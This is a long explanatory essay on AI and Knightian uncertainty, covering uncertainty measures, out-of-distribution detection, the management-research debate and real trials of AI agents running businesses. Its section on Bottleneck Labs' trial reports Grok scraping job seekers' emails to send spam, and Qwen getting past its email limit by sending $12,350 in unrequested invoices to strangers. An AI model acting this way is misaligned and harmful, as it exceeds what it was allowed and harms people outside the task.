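Their disagreement makes it possible to divide uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself and remains however much data the company collects. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data could remove. Both can be measured with entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero for a certain answer and 1 bit for a fair coin:

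H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + I(Y; Θ)

The left side is the total, and the first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The last term, the mutual information between the answer Y and the model Θ, is the epistemic part. It measures how much, on average, finding out which model is right would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Suppose two models estimate the chance that a claim came from a fire and not a flood:

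| Model A | Model B | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The average prediction is 50% in both of the last two rows, but more data could help only where the models disagree. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* makes the related argument that a single probability distribution can't show whether someone believes two things equally or knows nothing about either.

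*Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) illustrates Knightian uncertainty with a gambler who faces ten doors, each leading to a roulette wheel with different odds. If the gambler knows the odds on all ten wheels, the formula above can measure their uncertainty about which game they will play. But if one door leads to a card game, the formula has no entry for it. Like a set of distributions, the formula is better suited to cases with little data than to cases where some possible outcomes are unknown.

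More data can make an ensemble worse at spotting new cases. As the training set grows, its members converge on the same model, so their predictions stop differing even on cases unlike any in the training data. An insurer with five models trained on a million claims might find that all five classify its first ransomware attack as a fire with high confidence. Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a closely related method, a probability distribution over the settings of a network's last layer, trained to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the data increased, the distribution narrowed and detection of new cases worsened towards the level of a single model.

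Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment in which researchers corrupted test images more and more severely. Calibration worsened for several methods, but least for ensembles.

### What the detectors measure

Li and colleagues think these failures all occur because the methods don't measure whether a case came from a different process. Confidence thresholds measure the model's uncertainty about which label to choose, and other detectors measure how unusual an input looks to the model.

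In a test on 14 image models, confidence-based methods with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of new ones on average. In a smaller test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. A network can learn to tell cats from trucks without learning what separates a cat from a dog, and a detector that used this network's internal features scored 0.537, barely better than guessing. Familiar images are also often mistaken for new ones. Photographs that contain several objects produce low confidence because more than one label is correct.

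Adding an "anything else" class helps only if someone can supply good examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice. Larger models trained on more varied data do better, but the gains come slowly. Even in the largest model they tested, some new images had features indistinguishable from those of familiar images.

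Some of the reported failures are less serious than they look. Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and over 90% of the examples from two other data sets passed as familiar. One of those sets has the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model's confident answers may often have been right. A company wants to know which cases its rule will get wrong, and a rule can get unfamiliar cases right. Tests can also contain mistakes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "new" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

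No detector can work for every kind of new case. If thieves invent a fraud that looks exactly like an honest payment, the inputs contain nothing to detect. Even when new cases look different, any detector fixed in advance accepts some range of inputs, and a new process could produce only inputs in that range. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves several related impossibility theorems but finds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. For example, if only a limited number of inputs are possible and new cases never have the same inputs as old ones, a program can flag everything it hasn't seen before.

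The theorems also depend on a strict definition of learning, in which one amount of data must be enough for every process considered. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several negative results become positive if the amount needed may vary from one process to another. This helps a company less if it doesn't know which process it faces, because it can't tell when it has enough data.

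### Language models that guess

A general-purpose language model can recognize a pizza, so it avoids the cat-and-dog network's mistake, but its stated confidence can still be a poor guide to whether it is right. In a test Valdenegro-Toro describes, researchers showed Claude a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto and blurred it step by step. Claude's answers changed from the correct bridge to Lake Como in Italy, and its stated confidence didn't show which answers were wrong.

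A test can also measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The guessing rate is the number of questions the model answered wrongly divided by the number it either answered wrongly or declined to answer.

A low rate doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more reliable. Suppose two models face 1,000 questions, with made-up figures for what each one knows and how often it guesses:

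| | Correct | Wrong guesses | Declined | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 700, guesses on 50% of the rest | 700 | 150 | 150 | 82% |
| Knows 300, guesses on 10% of the rest | 300 | 70 | 630 | 81% |

A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Such a test also needs questions whose answers somebody already knows, which rules out asking whether an unbuilt product will sell.

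*Free Energy Heuristics* tried to test models on questions without known answers. Seven models answered 31 "Knightian" questions, of which 20 were forecasts, nine involved invented people or things, and two were strategic dilemmas. The only answer counted as correct was "cannot be determined". The models chose it 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, but 62.1% of the time when they reasoned step by step without a length limit. Accuracy on 14 control questions with definite answers hardly changed.

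The effect was strong in three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, uncertain in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o taken separately, and reversed in the smallest model. All seven models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

The test measures willingness to abstain, so a program that always printed "cannot be determined" would get full marks on the Knightian questions. One of the example forecasting questions is whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total trade by 2030. The test counts "no" as an error, but a forecaster could reasonably think "no" much more likely than "yes". The plan was to take about half of the forecasting questions from platforms such as Metaculus, whose users answer them with probabilities. If a model reasons its way from "cannot be determined" to "probably not", the scoring doesn't distinguish overconfidence from a useful forecast.

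Another question in the same collection shows why abstaining isn't always possible. Five companies must each decide whether to adopt a safety standard, at a cost of $500,000. If at least three adopt it, all five gain $1.2 million each. If fewer do, a regulator may impose audits costing $1.5 million on each company that didn't adopt it, and nobody knows how likely that is. The approved answer is again "cannot be determined", but a company that makes no decision has not adopted the standard and could still face an audit.

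Suppose each of the other four is equally likely to adopt the standard or not. Exactly two of them then adopt it 37.5% of the time, and in those cases the company's own choice decides whether everyone gains. That is worth $450,000 on average, nearly the whole cost. Avoiding the possible audits covers the rest if the regulator's chance of acting is above about 5%. The company still has to judge whether the other four really are that likely to join, but its judgment about the regulator is now much easier. In a pilot of the study, one small model chose "cannot be determined" in all three of its direct answers to this question and in none of the twelve for which it had to reason first, a change the test counts only as a loss.

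### Acting on a warning

Flagging a case is useful only if somebody can handle it better. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 1.2% have new causes, and uses a detector that accepts 95% of familiar claims and misses 60% of new ones.

| | Claims | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cause | 120 | 48 | 72 |
| Familiar cause | 9,880 | 494 | 9,386 |

Only about 9% of the flagged claims are new. If it costs 100 kroner to have a person check each one, the insurer spends about 1,130 kroner for every new claim it finds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the insurer saves by catching a new claim, which the Good-Turing estimate doesn't measure.

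The right response also depends on how long the decision can wait. A bank can hold an unfamiliar payment for an hour and phone the customer, but a self-driving car may have only a second or two to react. A company could program a cautious fallback, such as the maxmin rule, but that rule still needs a list of possible results. The founder learns little from a warning that a product is unlike anything in the data, since that is why the founder wants to build it. Good and bad new products would both set off the detector, so the founder can't use it to choose between them.

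People have one clear advantage over a narrow classifier because they know about far more than the classes on its list. A clerk who reads the first ransomware claim will notice that there was no fire. A general-purpose language model would probably notice too, so this advantage is much smaller than it was in 2017.

Passing a case to a person also requires that person to be paying attention. The thesis on calibration mentions a fatal 2016 crash in which Tesla's Autopilot mistook the side of a white truck for bright sky, and suggests that a measure of uncertainty might have prevented it. The driver, who was supposed to be supervising, didn't brake either.

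It is unclear whether people are better than models at recognising the limits of their knowledge. Good forecasters give well-calibrated probabilities for listed events, but entrepreneurs tend to be overconfident. Neither Li and colleagues nor *Free Energy Heuristics* gave people the same test as the models. A fair comparison would mix familiar and new cases, let people and models either answer or pass, and penalise them for wrong answers and for passing too often. It would also have to score what they did with the new cases, because someone can recognise every new product as new without knowing which ones will sell.

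## 2018 onwards: The argument over AI and Knightian uncertainty

In 2018 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said, "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." Felin and Holweg (2024) quote this in *Theory Is All You Need* and disagree. They are among the management researchers who think that uncertainty leaves some decisions to people. Others think machines are already making such decisions well.

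In *Entrepreneurial action, creativity, & judgment in the age of artificial intelligence*, Townsend and Hunt (2019) expected AI to offer new solutions to "modal uncertainty", which is uncertainty about what is possible rather than how likely it is. By the end of 2023 they were more doubtful.

### Four problems for an entrepreneur

In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025; published online in December 2023) accept that AI can give entrepreneurs better predictions, but argue that the value of those predictions depends on whether AI can handle four linked problems through which Knightian uncertainty appears in business. The table applies these problems to a founder with a new device.

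| Problem | Example | Meaning of "unmeasurable" |
|---|---|---|
| Actor ignorance | The founder doesn't know what customers would pay, or that a laboratory abroad is building the same device. | Thin data for the price. Open outcomes for the laboratory, if the founder never thought of a rival. |
| Practical indeterminism | Sales depend on thousands of customers, shops and reviewers who influence one another, so nobody can work out the result in practice. | Mostly thin data, because each market runs only once. |
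| Agentic novelty | Somebody invents a product that was on nobody's list. | Open outcomes |
| Competitive recursion | Rivals respond to the founder, the founder responds to them, and so on. | A changing process, and open outcomes if a rival invents a new response. |

People faced all four problems long before AI existed, so the problems count against AI only if there is reason to think that machines handle them worse than people do. Machines probably handle actor ignorance better, since a program can read every published patent application and may find the foreign laboratory.

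A program can handle competitive recursion if the possible moves are known. Suppose ten firms are considering a market that brings in 10 million in total, shared equally among the firms that enter, and entry costs 2 million. A model correctly calculates that a lone entrant would earn 8 million. If all ten firms follow the same model and enter, each spends 2 million to bring in 1 million, and so loses 1 million.

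A better model allows for the other firms. Suppose each enters with probability p. Together they collect 10 million unless all of them stay out, and on average 10p firms share it, so the expected profit from entering, in millions, is

(1 − (1 − p)¹⁰) / p − 2

This is zero when p is almost exactly a half. Each firm then does no better than it would by tossing a coin, and none expects to make money. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* investigates whether something similar could happen across whole industries, with AI agents exploring markets so quickly that no valuable positions remain. Knight's theory predicts the same result for any method that all rivals share, whether people or machines use it.

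### Processes without shortcuts

Townsend and colleagues base their limit on computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later state faster than by going through every step. Compound interest is reducible, because one formula gives the balance after a thousand years. Wolfram's standard example of an irreducible process, Rule 30, is a pattern of black and white cells. Each cell in a new row is black if exactly one of two conditions holds:

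- the cell above and to the left is black;
- at least one of the cells directly above, and above to the right, is black.

If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, the first four rows grown from one black cell are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. A computer seems to have to work through all the earlier rows to find whether a cell in the millionth row is black or white.

If markets develop like this, a program can't use data on the early steps to jump ahead to the result. Neither can a founder, because irreducibility is a property of the process and restricts anyone who tries to predict it. To argue that irreducibility limits only AI, Townsend and colleagues would have to show that people can do something computation can't. In their 2024 paper on Knight's writings, they trace his uncertainty partly to a world that is not fully determined, which would be an obstacle for people too.

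Irreducibility also differs from all three meanings of "unmeasurable". Rule 30 never changes, data about it are plentiful, and every cell is either black or white. It resembles Savage's chess problem, in which the list of outcomes is complete but too long to examine. So irreducibility goes beyond distribution shift, but it is a limit on computing power that faster computers can relax a little.

Devereaux and Koppl (2024), in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, apply a related limit to any observer. They model systems that keep producing new things, and show that someone inside such a system can theorise about it only locally, from their own frame of reference. Such observers can also "agree to disagree", which the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 is impossible for two rational people who start with the same probabilities and both know each other's current ones. Devereaux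 and Koppl's result helps explain why a founder and an investor might discuss a venture at length and still disagree. A language model also draws on partial information, but this information differs from the founder's, which is a reason to use both.

van den Hauwe (2023), in *Why Machines Will Not Replace Entrepreneurs*, goes further than Townsend and colleagues and claims that general AI is impossible. He argues that nobody can model a system as complex as the human mind well enough to reproduce its abilities. He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that every problem-solving method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

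Suppose a program predicts whether each of three products will succeed, and all eight possible sequences of successes and failures are equally likely. A program that always predicts success, one that always predicts failure and one that copies the previous result will each get 1.5 right on average. The no free lunch theorem, which generalises this result, is correct, but it applies equally to an entrepreneur's brain. It also averages over worlds with no patterns, whereas the real world has some, which is why insurers can stay in business. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and a machine likewise does not have to model a human mind to do an entrepreneur's job.

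Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, responded to Townsend and colleagues by calling for a change in the concept of Knightian uncertainty. Ramoglou's own theory, that customers can be disposed to buy a product before anyone makes it, suggests one possible change. On that view, part of the founder's uncertainty is about the present, and a machine could reduce that part without computing the future. Syracuse University's page on Townsend's co-author Judy Rady lists the group's three-page rejoinder, *Do Androids Dream of Entrepreneurial Possibilities?* (2025).

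The same group has since worked on how people and AI might share the task. In *Paradoxum Ex Machina*, Rady (2025) proposes that entrepreneurs check an AI system's ideas by judging first whether they are possible and then whether they are plausible. A device that needs more energy than any battery can hold fails the first check, while one that works but costs more than customers would pay fails the second. An AI system could also make both checks, so the proposal doesn't by itself show that a person has to make them.

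### Flying before the data allowed it

Felin and Holweg argue that a language model's answers reflect what people have already written, because it learns which words go together in existing texts. A person, they argue, can start from a theory that the evidence doesn't yet support and use it to decide what to try and what to measure. They call this gap between belief and evidence "data-belief asymmetry".

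They imagine a language model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything people had written by then. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and Ptolemy's calculations on that basis predicted the planets' positions very well. The model's answers would contradict Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun, and would probably support astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print.

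Most educated people in 1633 would have given the same answers, so the thought experiment compares an ordinary model with an exceptional person. A program fitted to observations instead of texts might also have done better. Galileo's telescope had shown that Venus, like the Moon, has a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's system can't produce. Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, can produce them, so the phases alone wouldn't have settled the question.

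Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. Around 1900, leading scientists doubted that it was possible, and would-be aviators kept crashing. Wilbur and Orville Wright divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and this division told them which data to look for. Engineers calculated lift, in pounds, from

lift = k × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

with speed in miles per hour and area in square feet. The usual value of k was 0.005. In 1901 the Wrights' glider lifted much less than this implied, so they measured the forces again and put k at about 0.0033. They also tested about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel.

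For a wing of 510 square feet at 30 miles per hour, with a lift coefficient of 0.5, the old value of k gives a lift of about 1,150 pounds and the Wrights' value gives about 760. Their 1903 aeroplane weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. A designer who trusted the old figure could have built a 1,100-pound machine of the same size, and it would have stayed on the ground.

A rule fitted to the published figures would have repeated the error. The Wrights corrected it by collecting better data, and a program that can order experiments could do the same. The example is therefore strongest against a rule that can learn only from existing data. The example also involves poor data rather than an unknown set of possible outcomes, because people had imagined flight for centuries.

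The Wrights also did not need to believe more than the evidence justified. They spent roughly $1,000 before their first powered flight, and in 1909 the US Army paid $30,000 for one of their aeroplanes. Leaving aside their years of unpaid work, anyone who gave them more than a 3.3% chance of such a sale could have justified the spending. A Bayesian who thought they would probably fail could therefore have run the same experiments.

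In the same paper, Felin and Holweg wrote that a model like this is "not able to generate new knowledge or solve new problems". AI's mathematical results in 2026 have refuted that. In September, for example, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem with a proof that nobody had published. Felin and Holweg had allowed for such developments in a footnote, where they said they were describing AI to date and that future systems might reproduce the human reasoning they had in mind.

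Mathematical problems differ from a founder's in important ways, however. Mathematicians had already stated the prize problem precisely, and a computer can check a proof line by line, so an AI system can quickly discard thousands of bad ideas before it finds a good one. A founder can test a new product only on customers, which takes longer and may alert rivals. Felin and Holweg accept that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was a major advance, but point out that people set its goal. They regard formulating a problem as a higher ability than solving one. The new proofs are strong evidence that training on old texts doesn't confine a model to old conclusions, but weaker evidence that it can choose which problem is worth solving.

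*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a test that comes closer to business. Language models, managers and investors predicted how real ventures would do before anyone knew the results. The leading models predicted the outcomes much more accurately than the people, some of whom did no better than chance. The paper treats this as evidence against the view that Knightian uncertainty and tacit knowledge put strategic foresight beyond AI, but only for evaluating ventures. Other people had already thought of these ventures, so the test didn't measure whether a model could come up with one.

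### What reinforcement learning leaves out

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying to maximise a reward, rules out Knightian uncertainty from the start. By Knightian uncertainty they mean, roughly, unknown unknowns. They are machine learning researchers who expect AI to keep improving.

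In a standard Markov decision process, the same rules apply during training and afterwards. Training a pricing program this way does not reward it for preparing for a new tax or a new kind of competitor, because neither appears there. Designers can vary the training conditions, but Lehman and colleagues argue that someone then has to anticipate which variations will matter.

They also call reinforcement learning "time-blind". An agent usually maximises a sum of rewards that count for less the later they arrive:

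G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is below 1. Suppose the pricing program makes one decision a day, with γ = 0.99. It can save 500 today by skipping a safety check, but this will lead to a lawsuit that costs 10 million in 1,000 days. The program values the lawsuit at 10 million × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 430, so it skips the check. An accountant using an interest rate of 5% a year would value it at about 8.7 million.

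A designer can move γ closer to 1, but this can slow down learning. Other methods maximise the average reward without discounting. According to Lehman and colleagues, these often assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, which a bankrupt company can't do.

Training is also usually split into separate episodes. If each episode lasts a month and begins with new customers, the pricing program loses nothing by overcharging people in the last week. In a real shop, those customers might not come back. Many training methods mix old and recent experience without recording which is which, so an agent can't detect that it keeps making the same kind of mistake.

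Reinforcement learning also treats risk narrowly. An agent that minimises only average journey time would rate a taxi that takes 40 minutes, give or take 5, the same as one that takes 40 minutes, give or take 20, but a passenger with a train to catch would care about the difference. Risk-sensitive methods can distinguish between the two, but only for the kinds of delay that the designer has included.

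Using many copies of one agent creates another danger. Suppose each of 1,000 delivery robots fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten robots fail each day, and hardly ever more than 25. If every robot fails in the same unusual weather, all 1,000 fail on one day in 100, which is still an average of ten a day. A thousand human couriers would make more varied mistakes, so this problem is worse for machines than for people. It can arise without unmeasurable uncertainty, though, since a company could estimate how often its robots fail together.

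These are limits of the usual methods, and designers can change all of them. A model may also perform well in conditions that differ from its training, though this is no longer guaranteed. Lehman and colleagues accept that language models cope with a wide range of situations in the open world, and suggest that enough varied data may cover most ordinary ones. They also call the failures of current models "a moving target".

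### The unfamiliar mushroom

Lehman and colleagues use a mushroom example to explain why better generalisation may not be enough. An agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. It then encounters an unknown species whose features resemble those of edible ones. The network classifies the mushroom as safe, but a sensible agent would leave it alone.

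Suppose a meal is worth 1 and death is worth −100,000. If the network's estimate of the chance of death is one in a million, eating has an expected value of about 0.9, so the agent eats. Now suppose the agent allows a 1% chance that the mushroom is a species its training didn't cover, and that half of such species are deadly. The chance of death rises to about 0.5% and the expected value falls to about −500, so the agent doesn't eat. The agent can therefore avoid the mistake and keep its ordinary expected-utility rule, provided that it allows for the limits of its training.

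Lehman and colleagues could reply that recognising a new case doesn't tell the agent how to respond to it. Leaving an unfamiliar mushroom alone is safe for someone with other food, but not for someone who is starving. A founder who avoids everything unfamiliar will never launch a new product.

The mushroom is an example of having little data about a new species, and possibly of concept shift. It is not an example of open outcomes, because the agent's list of outcomes already includes both "edible" and "deadly". The common inkcap would be a better example, because it is edible but makes people ill if they drink alcohol around the same time. An agent that can only classify mushrooms as edible or deadly cannot represent that result, however many mushrooms it has seen.

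*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) proposes testing agents on changes of this kind. In what it calls a game of Knightian uncertainty, the rules, rewards, available actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point. For example, an agent trained on variants of chess might suddenly have to play poker. The paper places such cases at the far end of a scale of distribution shift. But the usual classification of shifts compares probabilities over a fixed set of inputs and outcomes, so it doesn't cover changes in the available actions and observations. The test's designer knows about poker, so the designer can know of possible outcomes that the agent doesn't. A person who had played only chess would also have to learn the new game.

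Lehman and colleagues describe the world as being in a "constant state of bubbling creative distribution shift". They attribute this shift to billions of people, companies and now AI systems inventing things and reacting to each other's inventions. This is close to Frydman's explanation of economic change, and it applies to rules that people follow as well as to those that machines learn.

### Anticipate and train, or diversify and filter

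Lehman and colleagues call the strategy behind most machine learning "anticipate-and-train". Researchers collect examples of every situation they can think of, train one model on them, release it, and hope that it generalises to the rest. They call evolution's strategy "diversify-and-filter", because evolution keeps producing different organisms and those that can't survive die out. Zebra mussels from Europe, for instance, spread through the North American Great Lakes in the 1980s without having adapted to those lakes beforehand. Lehman and colleagues think that science and market competition work in a similar way to evolution.

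This approach suits situations where the possible outcomes can't all be listed in advance, because a danger can eliminate a bad strategy even if nobody has listed it. Suppose a company faces five surprises, each with a 30% chance of ruining a given strategy. A single strategy has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of surviving all five. Running 20 copies of it doesn't improve those odds, because the same surprises ruin every copy. If the company instead runs 20 different strategies that fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 97%.

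The company can expect to lose about 17 of its 20 strategies. That may be acceptable if each is a small trial, but not if each is a power station, or for a founder whose venture is one of the 20. Filtering is also a way of learning from the past, because the strategies that survive are the ones that withstood past surprises. Lehman and colleagues mention trilobites, which flourished for over 200 million years and then died out.

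Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe a less destructive version of this filtering inside the body. The immune system recombines pieces of DNA partly at random, producing cells that can recognise substances neither the person nor any ancestor has encountered. The useful cells multiply, and the body survives the loss of the others, so the filtering can happen within one lifetime.

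Hamidi and Deacon recommend combining this search for novelty with ordinary optimisation. Some algorithms already do this by keeping the best solution of each of many kinds, instead of just the best one overall. A business could likewise test several different products at once and improve each one. Machines are well suited to this work, so Hamidi and Deacon's argument is a criticism of how researchers train machines rather than a reason why machines can't replace entrepreneurs.

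### Judgment as search

*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* takes the opposite side from van den Hauwe. Its title recalls the "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science hasn't yet explained. The paper tries to find a testable version of the claim that AI can't show entrepreneurial judgment, and argues that events are refuting the claim by any testable standard. Peter Klein, writing for the Mises Institute, holds that AI agents can have only derived judgment. Because his view depends on who has authority, no test of ability could refute it.

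The paper links entrepreneurial judgment to George Stigler's theory of search. In that theory, a buyer keeps asking for prices as long as the expected saving is larger than the cost of asking again. Suppose suppliers' quotes for a part are spread evenly between 100 and 200, and each new quote costs 2 to obtain. If the best quote so far is b, the expected saving from one more is

(b − 100)² / 200

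This equals 2 when b is 120, so the founder should stop at the first quote of 120 or less. A program can easily follow this rule. The paper also compares the structure of language models to constrained maximisation, or getting as much of something as possible within a limit such as a budget.

If entrepreneurial judgment is a search of this kind, there is no reason to reserve it for people. But this rule requires the founder to know how the quotes are spread. A founder buying a part that nobody has made before has to estimate the spread from little data while searching. The rule also doesn't cover a supplier who suggests a new material that makes the part unnecessary. "Any standard" is too strong as well. A sceptic could ask for an AI agent that repeatedly makes a profit from products that it chose itself and that are unlike anything on sale. That standard is strict, but evidence could show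 that an agent had met it.

Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, are more cautious and treat AI as an aid to human decisions. They think it can scan for matters that need attention, help formulate problems, suggest unusual alternatives, model scenarios and speed up experiments. Faster experiments are especially useful when forecasts are poor. Suppose 8% of a founder's ideas are good, a trial reliably identifies them, and the founder has 100,000 to spend. If each trial costs 100,000, the founder can test one idea and has an 8% chance of finding a good one. If AI reduces the cost to 10,000, the founder can test ten independent ideas and has a 57% chance of finding at least one good one. A trial can also reveal a problem that neither the founder nor the AI system had listed.

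In Weiser and von Krogh's account, a person still makes the decision. Since 2025, companies have tested giving an AI agent control of the money.

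## 2025–2026: AI agents given money to run businesses

The first well-known trial took place in Anthropic's San Francisco office in early 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and chatted with customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop ran for about a month and lost money.

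Most of Claudius's mistakes had little to do with uncertainty. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. Claudius could have avoided these mistakes by checking a few figures.

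Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the two companies switched to newer Claude models and gave Claudius better tools, such as a display of what each item had cost. They also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. A second agent, added as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused.

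One episode came closer to the problem of open outcomes. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January. Both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Neither agent had considered that the deal might be illegal, but unlike ransomware in 1970, the law already existed and a search could have turned it up.

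Customers also learned to exploit the agent. *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested one of the machines and, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), talked it into giving away its entire stock. This resembles the problem Lucas described, because people changed their behaviour once they saw how the agent responded.

Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, says the vending machines have since become so reliable that they are almost boring. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him as doubting that humans could do much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so, because his company runs a platform for autonomous businesses.

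### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how well models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. Each model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the site. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

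In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI, a research institute, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times the best model's score, though this is not a measured human result. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month. At that pace models would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000, but a linear projection is unreliable in a field that changes this fast.

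*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates 500 days of a start-up in a changing market that the agent can only partly observe. Such a simulation contains few surprises for its designers, even if it surprises the agent. In Vending-Bench 2, for example, an agent may not expect a trusted supplier to go out of business, but somebody programmed that event. A developer could run the simulation thousands of times and measure how often each event occurs, which would turn the uncertainty into risk.

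### A shop and a café

Andon Labs next gave agents real premises. In San Francisco, Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models, received $100,000 to open a shop, according to the podcast episode *World's first AI store manager*. Luna signed a lease, bargained with suppliers and hired staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. In September 2026, Slashdot carried a reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. In *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, Schäfer also reported losses but said the employees were satisfied.

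In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. Pandey (2026) explains in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people reviewed the dismissal and carried it out. In Klein's terms, Luna's judgment was therefore only derived.

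The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of just over $21,000. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and manages the baristas through a chat service. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports revenue of 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, in the first two weeks. Mona sold one customer 300 free-coffee vouchers for $952 and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. Neither deal was on a price list, although the voucher buyer had already wanted to give away coffee.

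The early revenue didn't last. By mid-May total sales had reached only about $5,700, and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that less than $5,000 of the budget remained. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Curiosity may have brought in the first customers. If so, the opening fortnight was a poor guide to normal trade, and using a rule fitted to it would have led the café to order far too much bread in November.

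Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Daily Sabah attributes much of the spending to one-time setup costs, so Landymore (2026) is probably unfair to suggest, in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, that needless supplies used up the budget. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought that earlier orders had dropped out of the model's limited memory. Better record-keeping could fix that, but it wouldn't bring in customers.

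### Seven agents, eleven visitors

Andon Labs had picked the kind of business for the shop and the café, but another company, Bottleneck Labs, let seven agents choose their own. Its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes the trial. Each agent had $300, a computer and a bank account, and was told to make as much money as it could in 72 hours.

The agents earned nothing except $5 that one of them paid itself. They spent about $360 from their accounts, and running the models cost roughly another $2,800. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break.

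Some of the active agents did harm. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent unwanted offers to rewrite their CVs. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's software. When it reached its outgoing email limit, it began sending invoices instead, because the payment company would email those for it. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

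All this activity brought only 11 real visitors. If each had a 4% chance of buying, about typical for a human-run website, the chance of no sales would be 0.96¹¹, or 64%. The agents clearly failed to reach customers, but 11 visitors are too few to tell whether anyone wanted what they were selling.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier 24-hour trial in which the model took over a working phone app with 61 users, so it didn't have to invent a product. It gained five users, earned no revenue, and ended with $99.50 less cash.

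### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a trial with stricter rules and better results. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), every business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a browser, and the agent could start other agents to help.

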